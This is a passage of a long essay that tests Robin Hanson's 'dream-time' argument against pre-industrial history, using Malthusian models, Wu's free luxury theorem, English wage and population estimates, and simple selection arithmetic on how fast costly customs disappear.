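# Costly values in pre-industrial societies: a historical test of the dream-time argument

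## The dream-time argument and what it implies about the pre-industrial past

The dream-time argument, which the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University put forward in 2009, compares the present with the rest of human history. Hanson argued that people in rich modern societies hold many values that help them neither survive nor leave more descendants, and that their wealth makes this possible. He also argued that their distant descendants will be poor again, will compete with one another, and will have lost such values. The name comes from the "dreamtime" of Aboriginal Australian tradition, a founding age whose events set the values and laws of later life. Hanson expects our own age to become a time of legend in much the same way.

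Most of the argument concerns the far future, which nobody can observe, but it relies on a general link between poverty and behaviour that can be tested against history. Before about 1800 most people lived with little to spare. Yet they fed monks and nuns who had no children, hauled stone for pyramids and cathedrals, spent heavily on funerals and feasts, and left many days of the year unworked. Whether these practices count against Hanson's argument depends on his exact claim, which is more careful than the short version suggests.

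### From growth to scarcity to adaptive values

Hanson made this argument in "This is the Dream Time", a post of 28 September 2009 on his blog Overcoming Bias. The online collection *Our Motives* includes the full text and several sequels. He starts from the fact that income per person has risen in recent centuries because total income has grown faster than population.

Hanson thinks this cannot last, partly for physical reasons. If income doubled only once a century, a slow pace by modern standards, it would double ten thousand times in a million years, growing by a factor of about 10³⁰⁰⁰. Our galaxy holds around 10⁷⁰ atoms. Better designs can add value without using more matter, but each atom would eventually have to yield about 10²⁹³⁰ times the entire income of today's world, and Hanson expects discovery itself to run into diminishing returns. The problem would arise long before a million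 years had passed, since income that doubles once a century grows 10⁷⁰-fold in roughly 23,000 years.

Slower economic growth would make people poorer only if population outgrew the economy, and at present it shows little sign of doing so, since richer nations have fewer children (the demographic transition). Hanson replies that there are exceptions, and names the Hutterites, the Hmong and the Mormons as groups that grow much faster than their neighbours. A group that keeps outgrowing the economy eventually makes up most of the population, and income per person then falls towards subsistence unless, he adds, strong central controls prevent it. *Is Kiryas Joel an Unhappy Place?*, an essay on Hanson's argument, reports that Kiryas Joel, a Hasidic Jewish village in New York State, grew from 7,400 people in 1990 to 18,300 in 2005, or about 6 per cent a year. These figures include people who moved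 in, and high fertility spreads a group's values only if the children keep them. Over a very long run, though, Hanson's argument needs only one fast-growing group that keeps its children.

A historian is most likely to object at this step. Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman, argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow food. According to *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), a post on a history blog, he took the growth rate of an unusual period and projected it without limit. One could make the same objection to Hanson's use of the Hutterites. The post's own forecast, that living standards will keep rising, covers only the foreseeable future, while Hanson's covers a span in which almost any steady trend breaks. The historical record cannot settle whether scarcity will return, but it can test the next step in the argument, from scarcity to adaptive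 values.

Hanson bases that step on his account of why the present is so "deluded", which lists seven causes. Wealth protects people from their mistakes, so they can act on crazy beliefs and still live long and happily. He also thinks people evolved to put more effort into signalling (showing others their loyalty, ability or character) when times are good, because allies and reputation outlast most physical stores, and times have been good throughout the modern era. The other five causes have more to do with novelty than with wealth. Knowledge grows so fast that nothing seems impossible. Old habits of signalling fit a changed world badly. Abstract thinking, which serves partly to impress, now has to handle practical matters. Drugs and art are far stronger than anything people once had around a campfire, and professional storytellers and persuaders are far better at their work.

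Medieval peasants had none of the wealth and little of the novelty that Hanson lists as causes. Professional persuasion, another of his causes, applies in part because peasants had priests. But if peasants kept up an expensive and useless custom for centuries, most of Hanson's causes cannot explain it.

In *Dreamtime Drift*, a 2024 post for the essay's fifteenth anniversary that links it to his later work on cultural drift, Hanson writes that he had already noticed "big recent cuts in cultural variety and selection pressures". Selection here means the process by which some ways of life spread because the people who follow them leave more successors. Wealth weakens selection through deaths, since it protects people from dying of their mistakes, but not selection through births. A couple who prefer travel to parenthood may live to ninety and leave no descendants, while the Hutterites outgrow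 them even in a rich society. Near subsistence, selection works through both deaths and births, which ought to make the centuries before 1800 favourable ground for Hanson's argument.

### Fewer non-adaptive values, or none?

In the 2009 post, Hanson compares earlier people with us and does not claim that they had no non-adaptive values. He writes that our lives are "far more dominated by consequential delusions" than those of our ancestors, whose behaviour was "usually adaptive" and whose illusions "rarely made them much worse off". The 2024 restatement is also comparative, saying that ancestors and descendants alike have "incomes closer to subsistence and behavior closer to adaptive". A single convent or pyramid therefore does not refute the claim. Testing it requires knowing how much people gave up for convents and pyramids in total, and whether that comes close to what modern people forgo.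 Any medieval custom would struggle to match Hanson's leading example of modern waste, the demographic transition, in which people use far less than the full reproductive opportunity their wealth gives them.

The ancestors in the comparison are also hunters, living in small bands in a thinly connected world. Farmers, who make up most of recorded history, hardly appear. In *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson suggests that people acted like farmers when farming required it, and drift back to older and more natural-feeling forager ways as they get rich. If so, farmers held their values out of need, and the argument covers them too. He makes one exception that matters for the historical evidence. In the 2019 sequel "Dreamtime Social Games", he observes that comfortable elites, from Versailles to the Japanese court of *The Tale of Genji*, have always drifted towards wit, beauty and intrigue and away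 from useful skill. A rich and dreamy elite in a poor society is therefore consistent with his argument, but ordinary people near subsistence voluntarily bearing large costs for many generations would contradict it.

Hanson is less guarded about the future. His 2009 post ends with "slow stable adaptive eons", and another post describes descendants leading lives "well adapted to their world". But that second post also lists seven legacies of the present that might last, including standards. A unit of measurement puts almost no burden on its users, so selection would not act against it, and its survival would be little evidence for or against the argument. The interesting cases are legacies that do burden the people who keep them.

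### Terms, and a village feast

In a Malthusian economy, higher income raises population until income per person falls back. After good years, couples marry earlier and more infants live, and the larger population shares the same land. The subsistence level is the consumption at which births equal deaths, which may be well above what a body needs to stay alive. Where custom makes couples marry late, or where disease kills many, births and deaths balance at a fairly comfortable income. This model simplifies real societies. *Fireside Friday* calls Malthus's logic "ironclad" but finds basically all of his premises at least a little wrong.

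In biology, fitness means success in reproducing. Mesoudi (2011), in *Cultural Evolution*, gives the example of finches. A finch with a larger beak can open a wider range of seeds, so it eats better and raises more young. Its young inherit the beak, and large beaks become more common. His definition refers to the success of "an entity", and with human customs it is useful to ask which entity is meant. A celibate preacher's doctrine can spread to a thousand followers even though he has no children.

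A village feast can illustrate the remaining terms. In a farming village, every household kills a pig each autumn for a saint's feast. Devotion to the saint is the value. The feast is the practice, and an outsider can measure the meat and the days of cooking and dancing that go into it. If the households could have salted the pork and given it to their children in the hungry weeks before the next harvest, and a few more of those children would have lived, then the devotion is a non-adaptive value, one that leads its holders to leave fewer descendants or cultural heirs than they otherwise could. Cultural heirs are people who take over a way of life, whether or not they were born into it. The feast is a costly practice, meaning observable behaviour that uses food, labour, time or births and has no evident return in survival or reproduction. It may still have a return that nobody has noticed.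 An observer can establish that a practice is costly by measuring what it uses, but showing that the value behind it is non-adaptive requires a comparison with people who live otherwise.

### What the argument predicts about poor societies

Hanson's premises could support forecasts of quite different strength, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The boldest claim is that every costly practice disappears once people have lived near subsistence for long enough. A single well-documented costly practice that lasted a thousand years among poor people, with no offsetting gain, would be very hard to reconcile with it. Hanson's wording about the past does not commit him to this claim, but anyone who concludes from his argument that competition will leave no art or mercy at all is relying on it.

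A weaker forecast allows costly practices to survive but holds their cost below some ceiling. A village can spare a pig, for example, but not its seed corn. Testing this forecast requires quantities, such as the share of income a society spends on ritual or the share of adults who never have children, rather than a list of colourful customs. The forecast must also specify the ceiling to mean much, because a ceiling of 1 per cent of income would leave very little room for anything people care about beyond getting by, while 20 per cent would leave a good deal.

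Alternatively, the holders of a costly practice may slowly lose ground to rivals who do without it. On this view, a custom can be common for centuries even while it is declining. Testing this requires the numbers of holders and non-holders at several dates, and some way to tell whether the holders dwindled because of the custom or because of something else, such as a plague or a king's policies. A defender of Hanson could reasonably hold both that mildly costly practices decline slowly and that there is a ceiling on how costly a practice can be.

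A custom bears on these forecasts only if it meets several conditions. Its cost has to be measurable, because otherwise we can't distinguish a practice that used up a great deal of food and labour from one that used little but left impressive ruins. It must have lasted many generations, since fifty years is too short for selection to act. Its holders must also have lived near subsistence, alongside rivals who did without the custom. If they were richer, Hanson's cushion of wealth is enough to explain it, and if they had no such rivals, its survival shows only that nobody was competing. The condition about poverty applies to whoever bore the cost. A palace that a king built with rent from his estates is an elite taste like Versailles, but one built with grain and labour taken from villagers meets the condition, because the cost fell on people near subsistence even though the taste was the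 king's.

### Why a costly practice might last

Suppose a practice meets all these conditions and lasted anyway. There are three broad explanations, and they have very different consequences for Hanson.

The practice may have had a hidden benefit to survival, reproduction or group strength that offset the visible loss. Perhaps the neighbours who ate the pig lend grain in a bad year. In *Evolution of costly displays*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposes a subtler mechanism. Once people could talk, a teacher could gain by persuading others of a belief he did not hold himself. Henrich suggests that learners therefore evolved to look beyond a teacher's words for sacrifices that an insincere teacher would avoid. Such sacrifices make a belief credible and help it spread. Henrich offers this as a prima facie case and does not claim to have tested it conclusively. If a hidden benefit explains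 a practice, the practice is not evidence against Hanson, because the value behind it was adaptive.

The whole society may instead have borne the loss. If every household in the valley gives up a pig, fewer children survive, but the smaller population has a little more land per person and may eat about as well as before. No household gains on its neighbours because they all give up a pig, so selection has no differences to act on unless an outsider arrives or a household abandons the custom. This explanation seriously weakens the dream-time argument because it breaks the link between poverty and adaptive values. If everyone keeps a costly value, it can persist for a very long time even among people living at subsistence.

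Another possibility is that selection was at work but was too slow to matter. Households that skip the feast raise slightly more children, and their descendants will eventually outnumber everyone else's, but wars, migrations and bad harvests hide so small an effect over any period with written records. In that case, Hanson's conclusion still stands for the very long run, which is mostly what he writes about, but we can't be confident that a few centuries of competition would weed out costly values.

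These explanations predict different patterns. If the custom has a hidden benefit, households that keep it should do at least as well as comparable households that do not. If the custom is a burden that the society absorbs, the difference should appear between whole societies, mainly in how many people the land supports, and the custom should be vulnerable once outsiders or defectors appear. If selection is slowly removing the custom, households that keep it should do slightly worse than others, and their share of the population should gradually fall. Real cases may combine all of these, and the records are often too thin to separate them.

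### The presumption that old traditions pay

The evolutionary biologists Heying and Weinstein (2021), in *A Hunter-Gatherer's Guide to the 21st Century*, propose a rule that would let us skip this work. Their Omega Principle is that we should presume any expensive and long-lasting cultural trait to be adaptive. A 2021 blog review treats the principle as one of the book's central ideas. The economist Arnold Kling, in *Sermons from Evolutionary Biologists*, likens it to Chesterton's fence, the advice not to pull down a fence until you know why somebody put it up.

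The rule has merit as advice to reformers, since a tradition that has come through many famines may well do something its critics have missed. But it fails as a way to read the historical record, because applying it means deciding the answer before examining the evidence. In the passages Kling quotes, Heying and Weinstein write that fitness is "always about persistence", and that "Persistence is success". On that definition, a custom that lasted two thousand years is fit because it lasted. No celibate order or monument could count as a costly non-adaptive practice, however many generations of peasants it burdened, and Hanson's claim that poor societies hold adaptive values becomes true by definition.

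The rule also assumes what is in dispute. Long survival is good evidence of a benefit only if selection had both the time and the opportunity to remove the trait. That is usually a safe assumption for a bodily trait that has lasted a hundred thousand generations. But a tradition two thousand years old has lasted only about eighty human generations, and it may pass from teacher to pupil regardless of who has children. Presuming a benefit rules out, without investigation, the possibility that the tradition is harmful and has survived because society absorbed the harm or because selection was slow.

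Such a loose presumption is easy to apply selectively. Kling points out that markets also use a lot of resources and have lasted a long time, so Heying and Weinstein should presume them adaptive by their own rule. Yet they are hostile to the market almost every time they mention it in their book.

Hanson also treats a custom's age as evidence that it was useful. In a 2010 post titled "DreamTime", he considers the view that stories please us merely by hijacking mental systems built for real pleasures. He rejects it because he thinks foragers would have evolved a resistance to imagination if it wasted valuable time. Since foragers had stories and art, he is "pretty confident" that stories and art served important functions, and still do. A year earlier he had put modern art and stories among the causes of our delusion. The two positions are compatible, since a taste can be useful in small doses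 and harmful in large ones. But if we assume that every forager custom had a function because it is old, while judging modern customs by their effect on births, the past will look more adaptive than the present whatever the facts are.

The solution is to measure a custom's benefit separately from its survival. For the village feast, this means comparing the number of surviving children in households that gave it and similar households that did not, or checking whether generous hosts received more grain when their crops failed. For a custom that supposedly strengthened a whole group, it means checking whether groups with the custom won more wars or held together longer than comparable groups without it. The comparison must be able to show that the custom brought no benefit. If a practice left its followers with fewer children but attracted converts, both effects should be counted, because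 a doctrine can spread even when its followers' families die out.

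## How a Malthusian economy absorbs a costly practice

If every household in a valley gives up a pig for the saint's feast, the population may shrink until the remaining people eat as well as their ancestors did. Economic historians have a standard model of how income and population moved together before 1800, and a small extension of it gives the conditions under which this would happen.

### Births, deaths and a single good

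In *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy*, the second chapter of *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark notes that a woman can bear twelve or more children, yet before 1800 the average woman had only about 2.005 who lived to adulthood. Even in England, whose population grew by half between 1300 and 1800, the figure was 2.049. Clark explains this narrow range by assuming that the birth rate rises with material living standards, that the death rate falls with them, and that living standards fall as population grows, because land is limited and each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before.

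Under these assumptions, income returns to the subsistence level whenever it rises above or falls below it. That level depends only on how a society's births and deaths respond to income, so technology has no lasting effect on it. A better plough eventually leads to a larger population with the same income as before. War and disease raise the subsistence level for as long as they last, and so does anything that lowers births, such as religious celibacy.

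English wages show how far subsistence income, defined as the income at which population is stable, could exceed bodily need. England's population was stable around 1400 and again around 1650, so incomes were at subsistence in both periods. Yet an unskilled farm labourer earned the equivalent of about eighteen pounds of wheat a day in 1400 and nine pounds in 1650, and two pounds would have kept him fit for work. He also had a family to feed and house, but a society at its Malthusian limit could still have a good deal left over for masses, feasts or days of rest.

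Clark's measure of living standards covers everything people consume, including religious ceremonies, so the effect of a costly practice is hard to see. If people begin to spend a tenth of their income on ceremonies that save no lives, the income at which births match deaths (the subsistence income) will rise. The society will look richer although nobody eats any better. Finding out who pays for the ceremonies requires a model that separates them from food.

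### Bread and flowers

Wu (2015), in *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?*, builds such a model with two kinds of goods, which he calls subsistence and luxury, or bread and flowers. People enjoy both, but bread increases population growth more. The distinction is one of degree, since beef is a luxury compared with potatoes but a necessity compared with diamonds. The pork at a village feast also falls in between, because the villagers eat it.

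In the algebraic version, each person consumes an amount x of food and an amount y of luxury, and chooses them to make this expression as large as possible:

U = x^(1−β) · y^β

U is the person's satisfaction, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the strength of the taste for luxury. With this formula people devote a fixed share β of their land and labour to luxury and the rest to food, however rich or poor they are. If H people live on an amount of land L, each person gets:

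x = A(1−β)(H/L)^(γ−1)

y = Bβ(H/L)^(γ−1)

A is productivity in food production, and B is productivity in luxury production. γ, which is less than 1, measures how well extra labour substitutes for land. If the number of workers on the same land rises by 1 per cent, output rises by γ per cent. Since γ−1 is negative, crowding reduces output per head of both goods.

Population then grows at the rate δ(ln x − ln x̄). Here x̄ is the food per head at which births equal deaths, and δ is the strength of the population feedback. Luxury does not appear in this expression at all, so a person with twice as many flowers has no more surviving children. If food per head is above x̄, population grows and food per head falls. If it is below x̄, population shrinks and food per head recovers. Food per head therefore always returns to x̄, and dividing the equation for y by the equation for x gives the amount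 of luxury that goes with it:

y = x̄(B/A) · β/(1−β)

In the long run, the taste for luxury affects how much luxury people have and how large the population is, but not how much each person eats. A population that devotes less land and labour to food must be smaller for each person to get x̄.

Wu calls the general version of this result the free luxury theorem. If people in an economy at a stable equilibrium come to want more luxury, their living standards will be higher once population has adjusted. More broadly, a culture that cares more about luxury always has higher equilibrium living standards than an otherwise identical one that cares less, provided that subsistence goods are not Giffen goods. People buy more of a Giffen good when its price rises, because the higher price leaves them too poor to buy anything better. Such goods are rare, and the formula above rules them out. Wu also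 assumes that the economy is isolated and its people are identical, and these assumptions matter far more for history than the Giffen condition.

### Doubling the taste for luxury

Suppose the two kinds of production are equally productive (A = B), γ is 0.5, and a religious revival doubles β from 0.1 to 0.2. People then devote a fifth of their land and labour, instead of a tenth, to shrines, candles and processions.

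| | Food per head | Luxury per head | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the revival | x̄ | 0.11x̄ | 100 |
| Just after the revival | 0.89x̄ | 0.22x̄ | 100 |
| New equilibrium | x̄ | 0.25x̄ | 79 |

At first the same number of people put less work into food, and each eats 11 per cent less. Deaths then exceed births, so the population falls. This leaves more land for each survivor, and the decline stops when food per head is back at x̄. By then the population is about 21 per cent smaller, since (0.8/0.9)² is 0.79. Everyone left eats as well as before the revival and has more than twice as much luxury. The people who lost out are those who died early during the adjustment and those who were never born.

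Wu also states that the equilibrium level of U rises with β. In this example, his formula shows U falling from 0.80x̄ before the revival to 0.76x̄ after it, but the two figures measure satisfaction on different scales because β has changed. Comparing consumption is safer. The later population has the same food and more luxury, which either generation would prefer.

The loss of population depends on how much land limits production. If γ is 0.4, so that land is more limiting, the same revival reduces the population by 18 per cent. If γ is 0.6, the loss is 25 per cent, because each death or missing birth frees less food for the others.

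The model also allows luxury to take any share of the economy short of all of it. With γ at 0.5, a people who devoted half of their land and labour to luxury would be a quarter as numerous as if they had devoted everything to food on the same land, and they would eat just as well. Hanson's premises might support, among other forecasts, a limit on the resources that customs can use, but population pressure alone does not imply one.

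### Poverty without rivals

Population pressure alone does not remove a taste for luxury from an isolated society where everyone shares it. Hanson's argument relies on both poverty and competition, but in Wu's model only competition can remove the taste.

Selection can work against a taste for luxury if some people do not share it. In the new equilibrium, a family that kept the old taste would put 90 per cent of its effort into food while its neighbours put in 80. It would eat 12.5 per cent more than x̄, and its descendants would multiply while the rest of the population stayed the same size. Wu notes, however, that where the luxury is a display of wealth, people who refuse to take part may eat better but attract fewer partners, and could end up with no more children than anyone else. In a second model, Wu shows how migrants from places richer in food could also gradually erode a luxury culture.

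The fixed share β is a less obvious assumption, because it means that a family close to hunger devotes the same fraction of its effort to flowers as a comfortable one. In *A Pomeranzian Growth Theory of the Great Divergence* (2021), households instead buy manufactured goods only once their income passes a threshold. Below it, extra income goes into raising more children, and an economy has left the Malthusian state once its households can afford manufactures. If all luxuries worked like this, Hanson's link between wealth and useless values would hold almost by construction, since nobody at the limit would have any luxuries. The free luxury theorem therefore matters for history only if people at the limit spent on things that did not help feed anyone.

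Wage data suggest that workers in two places could afford the same amount of food but different amounts of other goods. Wu reproduces figures for 1750 to 1799 that give a day's wage in both grain and silver. A day's work bought 7 kilograms of grain in both southern England and Vienna, but it earned 8.3 grams of silver in England and only 3 in Vienna. The English worker could therefore buy no more grain than the Viennese worker, but far more of the goods that were traded over long distances. Grain wages also ranged from 2.3 kilograms in India to 9.6 in Antwerp, so food per head was not the same everywhere. In the model, those gaps have to reflect either different values of x̄ or places that had not reached equilibrium.

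Wu also reports an earlier study of his own on England in the three centuries before 1800. Most researchers relate births and deaths to a single real wage, but he related them to how much workers could buy of particular goods. When pasture goods such as meat became cheaper, population growth barely changed. When grain became cheaper, it rose a lot, and almost all of this effect came from barley and oats, the staples of the poor, rather than from wheat. Barley and oats made up about 10 per cent of the economy, so these results imply that the other 90 per cent of what England produced hardly affected births and deaths.

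A custom that used wheat, beef and wax still had a cost, which in Wu's model is the food that the same land and labour would otherwise have produced. The land that grew wheat for a feast could have grown barley, and the men who cut stone for a church could have ploughed. The English results show that many goods people valued did not raise population growth, as the theorem requires of luxuries. These results come from one country, though, and prices of coarse grain may have moved with other causes of death, such as bad weather.

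Wu also co-wrote *Entertaining Malthus* (Dutta, Levine and colleagues, 2018), which presents a closely related model. It applies the Malthusian limit only to food and adds a second good that improves life without affecting population growth. An earlier abstract, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*, calls the two goods bread and circuses. The paper aims to explain how technology changed what people consumed, so it examines what happens when circuses become easier to produce. In the formula for y, this is a rise in B/A, which gives people more luxury for the same food without any change in taste.

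In Wu's model, living standards rise without limit if luxury production improves even slightly faster than food production, century after century. Wu accepts that this did not happen before the modern era, and concludes that some force beyond Malthus's must have held luxury back. He proposes migration. If he is right, selection against luxury was at work throughout history, which would support Hanson's argument. But Wu's inference depends on living standards having stayed flat, which historians dispute.

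### How strongly population responded to income

A costly new custom leaves people eating less until the population adjusts. This takes a lifetime or two if population responds quickly to income, but many generations if it responds slowly.

England has the best records, and Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, use its wages and population from 1250 to 1870 to estimate how population growth responded to income. They find that a doubling of real income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. The range reflects uncertainty about how many days a year people worked. Daily wages rose by 161 per cent between 1270 and 1440, a period that included the Black Death. If people worked as many days as before, incomes rose just as much, and population growth hardly responded. But there is evidence that workers took part of the gain as free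 days, a luxury in Wu's sense. In that case incomes rose by only 70 per cent, so the same change in population growth implies a stronger response to income. The estimated response is small but clearly above zero if working days varied, and too imprecise to rule out no response at all if they were constant.

A half-life expresses the same result in years. It is the time population, and with it the real wage, takes to return halfway to equilibrium after a shock such as a plague. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that before the Industrial Revolution the half-life was 356 years if days worked were constant and 115 years if they varied. They compare this with two earlier estimates for England, 107 years by Lee and Anderson (2002) and 431 years by Crafts and Mills (2009). The estimates vary widely, but even the shortest is more than four generations.

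With a half-life of 115 years, food per head would still be about 6 per cent below x̄ more than a century after the religious revival, and with a half-life of 356 years it would take three and a half centuries to recover that far. A luxury may leave food per head unchanged in the long run, but on the time scale of real institutions people eat less so that the shrine can have its candles. This would not cause many deaths, however. If births and deaths responded to food as weakly as they did to income in England, the population would at first shrink by no more than about 1 per cent per decade, which a single bad epidemic would hide. The same weak response would limit the advantage of a family that ignored the revival, since its extra food would bring it few extra surviving children.

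The expulsion of the Moriscos from Spain also points to slow adjustment. The Moriscos were descendants of Muslims whom the Spanish crown had forced to convert to Christianity, and they made up about a third of Valencia's population when the crown began to expel them in 1609. Chaney and Hornbeck (2016), in *Economic dynamics in the Malthusian era*, found that total output fell and output per head rose in the districts the Moriscos had left, as the one-good model predicts. But population and output per head had not fully converged with those of other districts by 1786, 177 years later. Chaney and Hornbeck suggest that cultural differences and extractive institutions, which let landlords take much of what the new settlers produced, may have contributed to the delay.

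Parish registers show part of the mechanism. Marco-Gracia and Guerrouche (2020), in *Une perspective malthusienne du repeuplement après l’expulsion des Morisques d’Espagne, 1610-1800*, traced families in five villages that Christians resettled after the expulsion and in three nearby villages that had never had Moriscos. People in the resettled villages married younger and fewer of them stayed single, so they had more children and their numbers grew faster, as Malthus would have expected of people with land to fill. But more of them also moved away, which offset some of the effect of the extra births, and wills suggest that the resettled villages were poorer.

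Slow feedback can still determine outcomes over many centuries. Ashraf and Galor (2011), whose result Wu reports, compared countries in 1500. Those with better technology had denser populations but not higher incomes per person, as the one-good model predicts for societies that have had many centuries to adjust. But the income figures came from the economist Angus Maddison and are partly guesswork for this period. Wu suspects that Maddison built a Malthusian assumption into them, which would make the finding partly circular. Clark objects, on the contrary, that Maddison assumed better technology must have made people richer.

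### How Malthusian was the past?

Several historians think the Malthusian account of pre-industrial societies is wrong, or true only of unusual times and places. Persson (2008) makes one of the sharpest criticisms in *The Malthus delusion*, a review of Clark's book. He points out that incomes were often far above subsistence, taking 400 dollars a year, at 1990 international prices, as a reasonable minimum. Even cautious estimates of income in the Roman Empire are more than twice that minimum, and the most generous are four to five times as high. Income in England in 1688 was about 3.5 times the minimum.

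Clark could accept these figures, because none conflicts with his definition of subsistence income. Persson's point about growth is harder for him to answer. European populations grew for most of the second millennium, except during disasters such as the Black Death, and a growing population by definition has an income above the level at which births equal deaths. Persson and his colleague Peter Skott built a model that keeps Malthus's population response and the scarcity of land but adds steady technical progress. Progress raises incomes while population growth lowers them, and the two balance at an income permanently above subsistence. Clark's equilibrium is the special case in which progress has stopped.

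The model of Bouscasse and colleagues behaves in the same way. They find the population response so weak that productivity growth of 3 per cent per decade would eventually double the real wage. They think this could explain long periods of prosperity such as those of ancient Rome and Song China, which critics often cite against Malthus. They therefore agree with Persson on much of the mechanism, but they estimate that productivity in England did not grow at all between 1250 and 1600. By 1630 England's wages and population were back almost exactly where they had been in 1300. Productivity growth may have slowly raised income in the Netherlands, as Persson thinks, but on this evidence it did not do so in late medieval England.

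Persson also calculates how much farm output must rise to support a larger and richer town population. If the share of people in towns rises from 5 to 20 per cent, and townspeople's incomes rise from twice to four times those of country people, output per farm worker must more than triple. If a tenth of the food is imported, it must rise by a factor of 2.2. He considers these numbers plausible for much of Europe after the eleventh century. His calculation shows how large a surplus farmers could produce, and that surplus could have fed monks and masons as well as lawyers and actors.

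Persson also objects that Malthusians cannot explain why a family with a little more income should have more children when it could raise fewer children better, or buy other things. The two-sector model partly meets this objection because families in it do buy other things. It requires only that the food they buy still affects births and deaths. Persson doubts even this, noting that Clark himself found no statistically significant effect of income on fertility in early modern England, and that, if anything, Clark's estimate linked higher income to higher mortality.

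*Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* adds that farming populations grew slowly, and that a plague, an invasion or a new technique usually arrived before they filled the land. On balance, new techniques, trade and investment in mills or draft animals created what the post calls headroom faster than people used it up. World population has risen more or less continuously since farming began, which is hard to explain if most societies had already reached their limits. The long half-lives for England support this argument, because a society that needs centuries to return to equilibrium will seldom go undisturbed for that long.

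The same post describes Wu's distinction without the algebra. Two societies that both provide 3,000 calories a day are equal by that measure, but one may have tiled roofs, good pottery and water from an aqueduct, while the other has thatch, no pottery and a well. Late medieval peasants often seem to have owned more things than Roman or early medieval ones, even where wages measured in grain had not risen. A society at the Malthusian limit can accumulate comforts of this kind, and also costly customs.

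DeLong's *A Brief Note on the Near-Absence of Pre-1500 "Economic Growth"*, by contrast, defends the older picture. It argues that for five thousand years elites feasted while the typical person stayed close to "barely enough", because population growth and predation cancelled every gain from new knowledge. This is compatible with much of Persson's evidence, since Persson uses average income, which a rich minority can pull up, and admits that little is known about how incomes were distributed. Even in a society whose average income is three times the minimum, many families may have almost nothing to spare.

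If many societies were not at the limit, fewer cases can be used to test the dream-time argument. A festival among well-fed Roman townsmen is weak evidence against Hanson. But societies below the limit were still subject to selection. Suppose a growing people eat 20 per cent more than x̄ and then go through the revival that doubles their taste for luxury. Food per head drops to about 7 per cent above x̄, and in Wu's model their growth rate falls by almost two-thirds. They keep growing, but a neighbouring people without the revival would fill the empty land faster and hold more of it by the time it ran out.

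Selection through births therefore depends less on whether people were hungry than on whether extra food still gave them more surviving children. The English estimates suggest that it did, though only weakly. Evidence of poverty is still needed to rule out Hanson's cushion of wealth, and a date before 1800 is not enough. The evidence must concern the people who bore the cost, such as what a labourer's wage would buy in the decades when he was paying for the custom.

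## How fast competition between groups and families removes a costly practice

Competition removes a costly practice only if some rivals do without it, and the speed depends on how many more successors those rivals leave. The rivals may be other families in the village, migrants from the next valley, a clan that wants the land or a conquering state. In the village that went through the religious revival, a family that kept its old habits ate 12.5 per cent more than its neighbours and could expect slightly more surviving children. This advantage was the only thing in the model that worked against the new shrines. People may also drop a practice because they see others living better without it.

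### The arithmetic of replacement

The selection disadvantage, s, can describe any of these channels. If s is 5 per cent, holders of a practice grow by a factor of 0.95 each generation relative to people without it. The simplest way to follow their decline is through the odds, meaning the number of holders for each non-holder. If p is the holders' share of the population at the start and p_t their share after t generations, then:

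p_t/(1−p_t) = (1−s)^t · p/(1−p)

Each generation multiplies the odds by (1−s), so the logarithm of the odds falls by −ln(1−s). For a practice to decline from half the population to one person in a hundred, the odds must fall from 1 to 1/99, which lowers their logarithm by ln 99, or about 4.6. Dividing 4.6 by −ln(1−s) gives the number of generations this takes. The table uses 25 years per generation.

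| s | From half to a tenth | From half to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,196 generations (54,900 years) | 4,593 generations (114,800 years) |
| 1% | 219 generations (5,500 years) | 457 generations (11,400 years) |
| 5% | 43 generations (1,100 years) | 90 generations (2,200 years) |
| 20% | 10 generations (250 years) | 21 generations (500 years) |

If a common practice carried a disadvantage of 1 per cent, competition would take longer to make it rare than farming has existed in most of the world. With a disadvantage of 20 per cent, this would take about three centuries, or a little longer.

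These times also assume that half the population already does without the practice, but defectors usually start out rare. If one family in a thousand gives up the village feast and s is 5 per cent, their descendants need about 3,400 years to reach half the population. A single epidemic could wipe them out while they are still few.

The same formula gives an upper limit on s when a practice is known to have lasted. Suppose half of a population kept some custom, and 2,000 years later at least a tenth still did. The odds fell by at most a factor of nine over those 80 generations, so s averaged no more than about 2.7 per cent. Shorter histories give much looser limits. If the same decline took 200 years, s could have been as high as 24 per cent. The limit is also uninformative for centuries in which no rivals were present, because there was no selection to measure.

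This calculation limits net selection, which is what remains after counting any hidden benefits and new recruits. If 100 families keep a custom and 100 do not, and the custom reduces its holders' surviving children by a tenth, the next generation would have 90 families of holders and 100 of rivals. If five of the rival families then convert, there are 95 of each. The holders' share has not changed and s is zero, although the custom still reduces their surviving children by a tenth in every generation. A custom's long survival therefore shows that its losses and gains nearly balanced, but measuring the losses takes separate evidence, such as counts of births.

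### From lost food to lost children

Most customs use up food and labour, and reduce the number of children only indirectly. The revival was a large burden, taking an extra tenth of everyone's land and labour. Bouscasse and colleagues' estimate for England, that a doubling of income raised population growth by 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, gives a rough idea of the effect. If food affected individual families in the same way, a family that ignored the revival would outgrow its neighbours by 1.3 to 2.5 per cent per generation. At that rate, the taste for shrines would still take between 4,500 and 9,000 years to fall from half the population to a hundredth.

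On the same figures, a custom that cost its holders half their income would have an s of roughly 7 to 14 per cent and would become rare in 800 to 1,500 years. The true s would probably be higher, because families so close to hunger would lose far more children than the English average implies.

A country's response to income may be a poor guide to differences between its families. *Survival of the Richest* (Gregory Clark and Gillian Hamilton, 2006) uses English wills, mostly from 1585 to 1638, to compare men's wealth with the number of their surviving children. The richest men who left wills had about twice as many surviving children as the poorest who did. This is much clearer evidence of selection through births than the weak link between national income and population growth, although many labourers owned too little to make a will.

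The gap in wealth between these men was also very large. If, for illustration, the richest had twenty times the wealth of the poorest, and the number of surviving children rose by a fixed percentage for each 1 per cent increase in wealth, then 12.5 per cent more wealth would mean 2.8 per cent more children, which is close to the upper estimate above. The wills are therefore evidence that wealth affected reproduction, but not that a modest expense had much effect.

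A fair comparison between people who kept a costly custom and people who did not has to match families by wealth. In a population that was barely growing, the many children of the rich could not all stay rich, so most of those who changed social position moved down, presumably taking some of their parents' habits with them. An expensive habit of the rich could therefore spread even if it left them with somewhat fewer children, because their wealth added more children than the habit took away.

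### Copying the neighbours

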